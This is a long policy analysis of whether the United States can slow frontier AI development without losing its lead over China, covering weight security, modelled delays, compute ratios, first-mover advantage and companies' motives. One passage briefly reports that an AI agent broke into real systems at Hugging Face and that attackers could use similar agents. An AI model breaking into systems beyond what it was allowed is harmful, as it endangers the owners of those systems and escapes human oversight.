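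Christiano thinks developers will probably need to slow down at some point in that process because they will no longer be able to control what they are building. Slowing down would then do little good if someone had already stolen the model or the methods behind it. The thief could carry on, so the American companies would feel forced to carry on too. Christiano therefore wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress now, until they can protect their model weights and research secrets.

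*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion from the standpoint of American national security. It argues that a lead is "functionally illusory" if another country can take most of it overnight. This argument does not depend on Parrack's main case for pacing, which is based on America's larger stock of chips.

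Both refer to 2024 work by RAND, an American policy research institute. It set out five levels of security for model weights, the highest meant to stop the most capable states. Parrack cites it for the view that frontier developers are not on track to withstand a state attacker and would probably need help.

More than two years later, Christiano and Parrack still consider the companies' security too weak, and the threat has grown. AI agents can now break into real systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and attackers could use similar agents. A stolen model would also be more useful. In 2024 it would have been out of date within a year or so, but a model that could do AI research would help the thief build its successor.

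The security argument is stronger than the argument from dependence in one respect, because it doesn't require China to slow down. Even if Chinese developers continued at full speed, the United States might gain by giving up two months of its lead to make the other four much harder to steal. But time alone won't improve security. The companies have had two years since RAND's work, and they spent them racing. Without security targets, and probably government help, a pause would give up part of the lead and leave the rest as exposed as before.

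The conditions for ending the pause also need to be clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the proposal as a pause "until our security and alignment are ready to handle pushing forward". Developers could judge whether their security met a set standard, but nobody knows how long alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what people intend, will take. A pause that waited for it could last far longer than the American lead.

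### How the proposed slowdowns compare with the lead

The AI Futures Project has modelled several of the proposals. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates of how much these proposals would delay two milestones. The first is AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

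| Waiting period before a new model helps with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has committed to the 14-day wait as an experiment. In both cases, the first milestone is delayed by about the length of the wait and the second by up to twice as much, probably because delays build up once AI does more of the research. The 60-to-90-day estimate is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The group stresses that its estimates are very uncertain.

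Which work the companies delay matters more than the length of the delay. In the same model, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because staff and AI systems would spend the six weeks improving methods for the next run. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

If the United States leads by about six months and Chinese developers don't slow down at all, the longer waiting period would use up a third of that lead by the time AI research is fully automated, and between 3.5 and five months of it by the second milestone. The United States would still be ahead by between one and 2.5 months, and by more if Chinese developers also slowed down. It therefore seems able to wait without losing its lead even if they don't, provided that nobody steals the models and the lead doesn't shrink for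 other reasons.

Pacing might also slow a developer less than it appears to. Parrack argues that a steadier pace could avoid setbacks, and notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a similar point in November 2025, saying that safety measures affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". But it was discussing safety rules that slow companies down only as a side effect, so its conclusion doesn't apply to a policy whose purpose is delay. If pacing didn't slow progress at all, it could still prevent accidents, but it wouldn't postpone dangerous capabilities.

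### Whether slowing without China is enough

The AI Futures Project thinks delays of a few months are helpful but much too short. Lifland writes that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead is far shorter than the slowdown he describes, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

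The group and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If an extra year of safety work would remove most of the danger, as Amodei hopes, American companies might get much of that year from their own lead and from whatever slowing they cause in China. If the work takes a decade, China's dependence on American models can't slow it for long enough. In the catch-up model, a follower that gets three-quarters of its progress from the leader still catches up about 11 months after the leader stops, and Chinese developers would have years to replace what they used to copy.

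Supporters of a unilateral slowdown reply that the fear of China is exaggerated. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the false Cold War belief that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. If Vagle is right, the United States has more room to slow than the six-month lag suggests. A slowdown of about a year could then be reasonable, but one of many years would be justified only if people had misjudged China's capabilities by much more.

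The AI Futures Project proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating hard for a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China by other means. tilmanr and Schaeffer want to know how far China could get alone because they are concerned with the same fallback.

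An opening pause could give Beijing a reason to drag out the negotiations, because the American lead will shrink each month if Chinese developers can keep advancing. If they depend heavily on American models, they will slow down during the pause too, and Beijing will give up little by agreeing to a deal.

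## The argument from economic might

If talks with China failed, the United States would still have its economic might, a lasting advantage in compute, capital, energy, industry and the ability to deploy AI widely. This advantage is larger than its six-month lead in models and harder to copy. DeepSeek reproduced the idea behind o1 in four months, but knowledge alone would not give a rival a warehouse of chips. A country with far more chips could give up some research speed, let its lead in models shrink, and still win because it could put much more AI to work.

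RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made an early version of this argument. It said that America's total compute lets its companies deploy AI broadly, try more approaches and support several leading developers at once, even if Chinese models become nearly as good. In October 2026, Parrack cited the same advantage to argue that the United States is in a strong enough position to pace the frontier.

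### How much research speed the extra compute buys

Parrack suggests that capping the compute companies use for research is one way to pace the frontier. Parrack puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. The advantage is smaller for individual companies because the American total is split among more of them. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

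Research does not speed up in proportion to compute. A lab with more chips can run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold edge makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally capable AI. This fits a square-root rule:

relative research speed = (compute ratio)^0.5 = 3.5^0.5 ≈ 1.9

The exponent is uncertain. At 0.3 the American lab would be only 1.5 times as fast, and at 0.7 it would be 2.4 times as fast.

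To match the Chinese lab's speed, the American lab needs the same amount of compute, which is about 29% (1/3.5) of its own. This holds whatever the exponent is. The other 71% could go to customers, safety and security. Parrack also suggests that the United States could use twice as much compute for research as China to extend its lead. That would take 57% of the American lab's compute and, under the square-root rule, make its research 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese lab's.

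Spillovers weaken this part of the argument, because the Chinese lab also learns from the American one. The table combines the square-root rule with the catch-up model, starting from a steady American lead of 7 points, or six months. It assumes that the two labs differ only in compute, that all the leading American labs make the same cut, and that the Chinese lab makes none.

| Share of research compute the American lab keeps | Its research speed relative to the Chinese lab's | Eventual gap | Eventual lag |
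|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 | 7 points | 6 months |
| 75% | 1.6 | 5 points | 4.9 months |
| 57% | 1.4 | 3.3 points | 3.8 months |
| 29% | 1.0 | shrinks towards 0 | shrinks towards 0 |

If the American lab spent twice as much as the Chinese lab, its lead in points would therefore halve instead of growing. It would eventually lose the lead if it only matched the Chinese lab's research. Parrack's claim holds if little knowledge leaks. If better security halved the rate at which the Chinese lab learned, the 3.3-point gap would return to 6.7 points.

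In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe how a company could make such a cut. They propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, then shift compute away from capabilities research. In their example, this research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, which leaves it with 30% of its original compute. That is almost exactly the level at which Parrack's American lab loses its speed advantage.

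They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. By the square-root rule, a company under that cap would do research about 9% more slowly than a Chinese lab that still spent 64% of its compute on research. The delay would be useful, but the cap would eliminate the advantage that Parrack relies on.

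### Where the 17-fold advantage in deployment comes from

Parrack's second claim is about using AI rather than developing it. If American and Chinese models were equally good, nine times the compute would let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers, in the economy or in the military. It could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still have more AI workers than China everywhere else.

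The ratio rises to 17 if China spends half its compute on research and the United States spends the same amount. With China's compute as 1 unit and America's as 9, the ratio of what they have left is

(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17

The United States has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has 0.5. Any resources China uses to catch up are unavailable for running AI, and here they take up half of what it could have deployed. Research reduces American deployment only slightly, so the ratio of American to Chinese deployment goes up.

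The calculation subtracts the compute for American research only once, but its conclusion would hold even if four American companies each matched China's entire research effort. They would use 2 units, and the ratio would be 14. The conclusion would also hold if the United States had only seven times China's compute, as Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency. Subtracting research compute once would then give a ratio of 13.

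The argument's other assumptions are harder to check. American companies would need useful work for all the chips they moved out of research, and those chips would have to run American models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. Data centre owners earn money from this, but part of the American compute lead then helps Chinese developers win customers.

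### Chips, power and capital on each side

The United States has a very large advantage in chips and capital, but little or none in electricity. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate of chip output in 2026, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's advanced B300 chip. ARI's *The Weakest Link* compares data centres' electricity use, and Chan gives the largest technology companies' spending plans.

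| Resource | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute, 2025 | 77% | 12% | RAND |
| Output of AI chips in 2026, in B300 equivalents | 6.89 million | 62,000 to 160,000 (Huawei only) | Feith |
| Electricity used by data centres, 2024 | 184 to 231 TWh | about 140 TWh | ARI |
| Planned spending | $650 billion in 2026 (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) | over $53 billion in three years (Alibaba) | Chan |

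RAND's shares give a ratio of 6.4 to one, somewhat below Parrack's nine to one. The ratio for chip output is far higher, between 43 and 111 to one, but China also gets chips from abroad, legally and by smuggling. Its position therefore depends heavily on how much foreign hardware it can obtain.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates Huawei's total processing performance at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and forecasts 2% in 2027. Anthropic campaigns for export controls and has an interest in showing that they work, but the IFP estimate is even lower, partly because IFP compares Huawei with all American output and not with Nvidia alone.

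The gap in electricity is small by comparison. Most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, so the figures are a poor measure of AI compute. They do show that China can already power data centres on a scale close to America's, but it lacks advanced chips to put in them.

### Three ways the compute argument could fail

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute in a national project while American companies keep theirs separate. Suppose the leading Chinese lab holds a fifth of China's AI compute. An American lab with 3.5 times as much compute as that lab would have only 70% of China's total, so a fully pooled Chinese project would be bigger than any single American lab. The American lab would stay ahead only if the leading Chinese lab held more than 29% of China's compute before pooling.

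Chips that China pooled in the national project would be unavailable to its businesses and army, so America's advantage in deployment would grow. In the same example, two American labs working together would have 1.4 times China's total compute, and Amodei's pacing plan already asks American companies to coordinate. China's pooling is therefore a threat mainly if law or rivalry stops American labs from combining their research when they need to.

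Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down. This is harder to answer because the two effects multiply. If the American lab's edge fell from 3.5-fold to 1.5-fold, the lab would need 67% of its compute, instead of 29%, to match the Chinese lab's research, and would lose most of its room for pacing.

Export controls could fail quickly. Before 2026, IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China that year if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If it approved sales of Nvidia's B30A chip, the ratio would fall below four. Astral Codex Ten, using IFP's figures, adds that smuggling at the usual rate would cut the ratio to ten even without legal sales. These ratios cover only new chips, so America's lead in total compute would shrink more slowly.

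American policy is unsettled. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the controls, but considered a middle path more likely than either. The case for pacing depends on how strong the controls are, and a government that wanted to slow its own companies would have more reason to enforce them.

Parrack's last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. American labs could then move the country's spare chips back into research. At full speed they would gain 14 points a year, while a Chinese lab with nobody left to copy would gain about 7.5 under the square-root rule. If the American labs had fallen 3 points behind, they would catch up in less than six months, and sooner if they learned from Chinese models.

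To recover, the labs would first have to notice that they were behind, and measurement errors of several points make that difficult. Recovery would also be much harder if the Chinese model were good enough to sharply speed up China's research. A reserve of chips is therefore good insurance against a small mistake that the labs discover early. It would be safer to start moving chips back before the lead is gone.

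### When models converge but incomes do not

Parrack assumes that the compute advantage lasts. *Decisive Economic Advantage* examines whether an economic lead could even grow by itself while rivals copied the technology. It models a leader and a follower competing in AI capabilities, deployment and compute infrastructure, with three kinds of feedback that could widen the gap:

- Better AI speeds up AI research.
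- Wider deployment produces data that improves the models, which leads to more deployment.
- Income from AI pays for more chips, which improve the models, allow more deployment and bring in more income.

The study calls the last of these the "hardware moat". It can work even if the technology spreads fairly freely, because the leader can use its extra income to buy infrastructure faster than the follower can respond. An American company could publish its methods and still extend its lead if it earned enough to keep building more infrastructure than its rivals.

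The study ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. It counted a lead as decisive when the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. Between 40% and 60% of the runs met both conditions, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how capital adjusted.

Nearly all of those runs relied on AI speeding up its own research. Only 82 of the 4,000, or about 2%, produced a decisive lead through deployment and infrastructure alone, almost always through the hardware moat. These shares depend on the model and the range of assumptions put into it, so they are not real-world probabilities. But they give little support to the idea that economic might alone leads to permanent dominance. A much smaller lead could still be valuable, and that is enough for Parrack's argument.

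A lead built on hardware is also slow to become decisive and fairly easy for a rival to block. In the study, a decisive lead took a median of 14.5 years by this route, compared with about ten years when AI improved itself. The study also tested cases where the follower responded by slowing the leader's research and limiting its ability to expand. Even when the leader already had five times the follower's income, these measures prevented a decisive outcome in over 90% of the cases driven by deployment and infrastructure, but in only 12% of those driven by self-improving AI. In both kinds of case, weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late.

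The model has only two blocs, leaves out alliances and military power, and does not specify which country is the leader. According to the study, China's skill at large-scale deployment and construction could give it an advantage without the best models, so the hardware moat could one day protect China.

### Whether adoption matters more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a different reason to worry less about who reaches the frontier first. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's ability to make breakthroughs from its ability to spread them through the economy. He argued that the second is often the better guide to long-term growth, because a new technology raises productivity only after many businesses learn to use it. He cites one estimate that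 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad.

Ding uses the Soviet Union as an example of a country that outsiders overrated because it was good at innovation but poor at adoption. Ding thought people were making the same mistake about China. To test this, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and adoption, then averaged each country's world rankings in each group, where a lower number is better. China averaged 13.8 for innovation, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for adoption, compared with America's 26.9.

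Other figures also showed an American lead. Over 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than double the Chinese share. The United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. Ding concluded that America's lead should endure and rejected the claim that American regulation would let China race ahead.

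If Ding is right, a few months' delay in the next model does the United States little harm, since most businesses don't yet make full use of current ones. American companies could spend a slowdown helping customers adopt AI and use the freed compute to serve more of them. But small firms need trained staff and affordable tools as well as compute, so a 17-fold advantage in compute might produce a much smaller advantage in useful work.

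Some of Ding's evidence is now out of date. In 2023 Ding wrote with two colleagues that Chinese language models trailed by years, but the lag is now about six months. Ding also listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that by 2026 Stanford researchers had found that China led the world in installing them. Zhou's *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (2026) likewise reports that the survey found China strong in AI for the physical world.

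China may therefore adopt AI quickly in factories and slowly in offices. Astral Codex Ten expects China to be strongest in applications, especially those involving hardware. It describes a future in which America has a slightly better model that answers questions in a data centre, while China's older model optimises factories and flies drones. In that case, the distinction between invention and adoption would favour China. In business software, by contrast, Anthropic reports that companies adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed American ones.

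Ding also warned that the argument is about economic growth and applies less to military power. A country that fields a new weapon first may gain from it long before the technology spreads through its economy.

### Whether a longer contest favours China

Pacing gives China more time to build up its own resources before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Its largest lead is in electric power. According to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (Adamson, Khan et al.), China has several times America's generating capacity. Time magazine reports that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and that this could become critical if China gets more chips. Connecting data centres to the American grid is so slow that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends using solar microgrids and wind power until they are connected.

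China's chip industry is growing too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. A factory cuts many chips from each wafer, which is a disc of silicon. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of AI processors a year for Huawei if it used all of this capacity to do so.

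Those processors would not all become working AI systems, because they need high-bandwidth memory, which Anthropic says China cannot make at scale. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* adds that SMIC's chips are slower than the best foreign ones, and that SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. American output is also growing, so Huawei's production can rise while shrinking as a share of Nvidia's.

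A shortage of compute might also push Chinese labs to find more efficient methods. Epoch AI notes that they have reason to try risky ideas that save compute, while a lab with much larger training runs loses more money if such an idea fails. Astral Codex Ten replies that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones, and that researchers in both countries already look for savings as hard as they can. Anthropic argues that compute also helps labs find better methods, because it lets them run more experiments.

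The United States' nine-to-one advantage in compute equals a little over three doublings. If China's compute doubled every six months, as it does in Gan's model, China would reach today's American total in about 19 months. If it doubled every year, China would need just over three years. By then the United States would have added more chips, unless a shortage of power or money prevented it.

Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as accepting a lag of one or two years in models while it spends about ten years catching up in chips, and predicts that China will solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. A slowdown of a year or two would therefore end while the United States still had most of its advantage, provided the export controls held. If the United States slowed alone, the many-year slowdown that the AI Futures Project wants could last until China no longer needed American chips.

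### Whether one company can rely on its money

Economic might protects a single company much less than it protects the country. A leading lab may have 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but its closest American rivals can buy similar chips and raise money from the same investors. If the lab cut its research compute to 29% of its current level, they would soon pass it.

Leading labs can still outbid weaker ones for chips and engineers. Suppose the leader's model earns $3 from an hour of chip time and a follower's earns $2. At a price of $2.50 an hour, the leader makes a profit and the follower loses 50 cents. Investors can cover such losses for a while, but they tend to prefer the company with better prospects. Wang writes that American labs earn far more than Chinese ones and use the money to attract engineers, many of them Chinese, who also come for the extra compute.

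Slower progress could weaken this advantage, although it might raise revenue at first. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises 2.7-fold, from 19% to 51%. If the company found buyers for all of that compute, it could cut prices by up to 63% without losing revenue. A company that has been turning customers away for lack of chips could earn considerably more.

The economic effect of slowing down depends on whether the developer's American rivals slow down too. If they did, customers would have no better American model to switch to, though cheap Chinese models would become more competitive as the gap shrank. If the developer slowed down alone, it would soon be selling an older model against newer ones. Its revenue per chip would fall, investors would have less reason to fund it, and its rivals could outbid it for the next generation of chips.

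Companies with other sources of income could sustain a slowdown for longer. Google's parent, Alphabet, can pay for data centres with advertising revenue, and Google designs its own AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors who expect rapid growth, so they would take a greater financial risk by slowing down first.

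## The argument from moving first

The strongest case for speed is that some rewards go only to the first developer to reach them, so a leader that slows down may lose them permanently. Economic strength could let a leader slow down and still win, but where only the first developer is rewarded, a lead of a few months could matter more than a large stock of chips.

### Being ahead and having moved first

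The idea comes from business research. Marvin Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010) defines the term as the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early. Suppose a company launches a product in January and a rival launches an equally good one in June. Until June, the company earns more because its product is better. It may still earn more in December because customers have built their work around its product. Only this lasting benefit is a first-mover advantage in the strict sense. The earlier extra income comes from being ahead, and a leader can lose it by slowing down and win it back later.

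Moving first does not reliably bring lasting benefits. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 1993 study that found nearly half of market pioneers failed. Earlier researchers had missed many of these failures and counted later, more successful firms as the pioneers. In a 2012 handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and David Montgomery report that pioneers in one large dataset were more profitable than followers for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. They also warn that strong firms may be more likely to move first, so pioneers' success may be due more to skill than to timing.

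UCLA Anderson Review cites 2005 research which found that pioneers keep their advantage best when markets and technology change slowly. A later study of European mobile phone companies found that the pioneers of second-generation networks had larger market shares and higher profits, but lost both advantages when the third generation arrived. Frontier AI companies release new generations of models within months, so an early position should be weak at this pace. The same research suggests that it would last longer if progress slowed.

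### What a company keeps once rivals match its model

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), who popularized the term "first-mover advantage," named three sources of lasting advantage: leadership in technology, control of scarce inputs, and the expense and effort customers face in switching. They later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

A pioneer can stay ahead in technology if it learns from experience and keeps the results to itself. This was hard even in older industries. Lieberman and Montgomery's chapter cites research from the early 1980s in which imitators copied patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's costs, and copied 60% of those innovations within four years. AI developers have far less time. In June 2026, Anthropic said that many other companies might have models as capable as Claude Mythos within six to 12 months, according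 to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). That would be about eight to 14 months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April. Learning would give the leader a longer-lasting advantage if it sped up the leader's next round of research, as in a software intelligence explosion.

Chips, power and skilled engineers are the scarce inputs in AI. A company that signs contracts early may leave its rivals short for a while, but Lieberman writes in his encyclopedia entry that buying up scarce resources seldom brings a large advantage. A rich follower can often outbid the pioneer. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) warned that Anthropic's commercial lead "could be fleeting" and pointed to Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI.

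Switching costs are the most promising source of first-mover advantage for a company that sells to businesses. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that more than 1,000 customers had contracts with Anthropic worth over $1 million a year. It put the company's net revenue retention at 140% or more, which means that existing customers as a group spent at least 40% more than a year earlier, even after accounting for those who left. These figures are evidence of strong demand, but they don't establish that switching is hard. Customers may have spent more because Claude was the best model for their work, in which case they could leave when it no longer was.

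An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said Anthropic still had to create switching costs by becoming part of its customers' daily work. Axios reported that some companies were already looking at cheaper models. AI agents could make it harder to switch suppliers if they learned a company's habits over months of work, since a new supplier's agent would have to learn them from scratch.

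Network effects look weak for AI products. One person's use of Claude does little to make it more useful to someone else, whereas a social network is worthless without other members. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products therefore lack the feature that most often keeps a pioneer dominant, and that many users choose models by cost and convenience. They accept that companies may find ways to keep customers. On present evidence, a head start is worth a lot to an AI company, but little of that value lasts outside large business contracts.

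### How long a model earns

The value of the head start depends on how long a model sells well before a rival matches it. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates OpenAI's finances for the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model. All of OpenAI's products brought in about $6 billion. Running the models cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and office costs used up nearly all of that.

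OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it launched GPT-5. If GPT-5 earned $500 million a month, it would have needed ten months to earn that back, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly. Their $5 billion figure is only an illustration of GPT-5's development cost, because some of the research also helped later models and some of GPT-5's development happened earlier.

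Prices fall quickly too. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance typically falls 50-fold in a year. At that rate, work that costs $30 today would cost 60 cents a year from now. A developer can charge a high price only while its model does something that cheaper ones can't.

A follower's lower price per token does not always make its model cheaper to use, however. In July 2026, Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens from Kimi K3, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thompson (2026) points out in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that Kimi reportedly needs significantly more tokens to reach an answer. If it needed twice as many, the saving on output would disappear. A leader whose model uses fewer tokens can therefore keep some customers even after a rival matches its abilities.

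Slower progress would let each model earn for longer only if rivals also took longer to match it. Suppose a model earns $500 million a month in gross profit until a rival matches it, and $100 million a month afterwards because its developer has to cut prices. At full speed, the developer replaces the model after four months, just as a rival catches up.

| What happens | Time until the developer's next model | Time until a rival matches | Gross profit per model | Average per month |
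|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes at full speed | 4 months | 4 months | $2 billion | $500 million |
| The developer halves its speed alone | 8 months | 4 months | $2.4 billion | $300 million |
| Everyone halves their speed, and rivals rely on copying | 8 months | 4 months | $2.4 billion | $300 million |
| Everyone halves their speed, and rivals rely on their own research | 8 months | 8 months | $4 billion | $500 million |

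The developer that slows down alone earns slightly more from each model but 40% less per month. If everyone slows down, rivals that do their own research take twice as long to catch up, so the leader's model earns twice as much. But rivals that copy the leader's model take about as long as before, because that model is already on sale. Knowledge spillovers therefore reduce what a leading company can gain commercially even from a joint slowdown.

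The company could still gain by spending less. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* describes a company that keeps half its revenue after paying to run its models. If it uses half its compute to serve customers, the income pays for the other half, which it uses for research. This works only if its compute stops growing quickly. Suppose the company wants three times as much compute next year, and wants to use as much for research now as it will use for customers then. Research alone would need 1.5 times all the compute it has now. Slower growth could therefore make AI companies profitable sooner, even if each model earned no more.

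Some of the profit goes to companies other than the developer. Teece (1986) argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets, the other things needed to sell it. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* adds that an inventor's share depends mostly on the nature of the technology and the strength of its legal protection. In AI, the complementary assets include data centres and existing customers. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with money and compute, and reportedly receives about 20% of its revenue. On revenue of $6 billion, that share is $1.2 billion. OpenAI roughly broke even during GPT-5's four months, and a payment of that size would turn the result into a loss. Google owns such assets, so it can still profit if it enters the market late.

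### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

If slower markets favour pioneers, companies that ask for a slowdown may be seeking protection from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes this charge against the September essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic was winning commercially, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed that every company adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already had. Karpf calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the share sale.

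Amodei answers that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, so the companies need common rules. Anthropic has also promised to admit outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, which is hard to explain as an attempt to gain an advantage over them. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, responded favourably to the plan. Axios placed both companies behind Anthropic, so they had little reason to support rules that only preserved Anthropic's lead. All three companies could still benefit from rules that kept newcomers out.

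Karpf doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them, while evaluators who depend on an AI company's goodwill may end up applying to work there. This is a good reason to want government enforcement, but it is weaker evidence that the plan protects Anthropic from competition, because evaluators with no power wouldn't slow its rivals either.

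Whether pacing protects a leader depends on how the rules are designed. A rule that made every company cut its research by the same percentage would tend to preserve the current ranking. A rule that applied only to models stronger than today's best would restrict the leader first and let the others catch up. Amodei's proposed waiting period for much stronger models is closer to the second design. Testing and audit requirements are more likely to protect the leaders, because complying would take a larger share of a small company's income.

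Companies also profit from arguing for speed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California safety bill, which it warned would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and linked competition with China to every policy it wanted, including looser copyright rules. Since companies can gain from either argument, their motives are a poor guide to which is right.

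### The claim that the first country keeps its lead

For countries, the claim is that the first to reach some threshold of AI capability would gain lasting power over the rest. According to Transformer, this idea entered American policy after the release of ChatGPT. Officials in the Biden administration came to believe that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". In this view, a lead of a few months at the right moment could determine who gained that advantage.

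Anthropic set out a more gradual version of the argument in a May 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028. In the paper, which scenario happens depends on whether the US government stops Chinese developers from distilling American models and from getting American chips through smuggling and overseas data centres.

| | Washington closes the gaps | Washington leaves them open |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
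| World market | Chinese companies sell mainly to a small group of autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Security | Democracies shut Chinese hackers out of many systems | Chinese hackers get further into critical infrastructure |
| Rules for AI | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

With the longer lead, China would have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gained in 2028. Anthropic expects the advantage to reinforce itself in the meantime. More countries would want to ally with the United States and buy its AI, more scientists would move there, and the larger alliance would have more influence over international rules. Beijing would also have more reason to cooperate on safety and trade.

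Some of these benefits could outlast the head start. Countries that build their public services around American AI would find it costly to switch suppliers. Software security is a clearer example. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those bugs will stay fixed after a Chinese developer has an equally good model. The advantage is partial, because stronger models will find new bugs and programmers will write new ones.

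A lead's effect on alliances and rules is less certain. The paper doesn't show that a country with the best models for a year or two would keep its influence once others caught up. In its second scenario, China gains the upper hand despite having slightly worse models, because it deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces.

The 12-to-24-month lead is also a goal that depends on new policies, since the six-month lead of late 2026 would have to at least double. Most of the paper's measures would do this by slowing China down, and none requires faster American research, so the paper is a better argument for guarding knowledge and chips than for speed. It also says that a close race would pressure companies to release models without enough testing, which is a reason to value a long lead even if it brings no lasting victory.

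### Why lasting victory might require force

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line. The space race had one, since only one country could be first to land people on the Moon. In a military contest, both sides keep developing new weapons, and inventions spread to any country able to build them. Anthropic partly agrees. Its paper says the word "race" can wrongly suggest that one side will eventually win for good, and describes a continuing contest instead.

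Arbel and Tokson then ask how a leader could make a temporary lead permanent. It could conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and watch it constantly afterwards, or force it into submission by threatening to annihilate it. They think any of these would be a catastrophe, and that supporters of the race should say openly if this is what they mean by winning. They also doubt that these methods would work against China, because many of its nuclear weapons aren't connected to networks that an AI could attack.

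This is a strong reply to the claim that a short lead is decisive. It has less force against Anthropic's gradual version of that claim, since fixing software and signing up allies require no coercion. Those efforts depend on how many months the leader has before its rival catches up. A slowdown reduces that time only to the extent that the rival can advance on its own.

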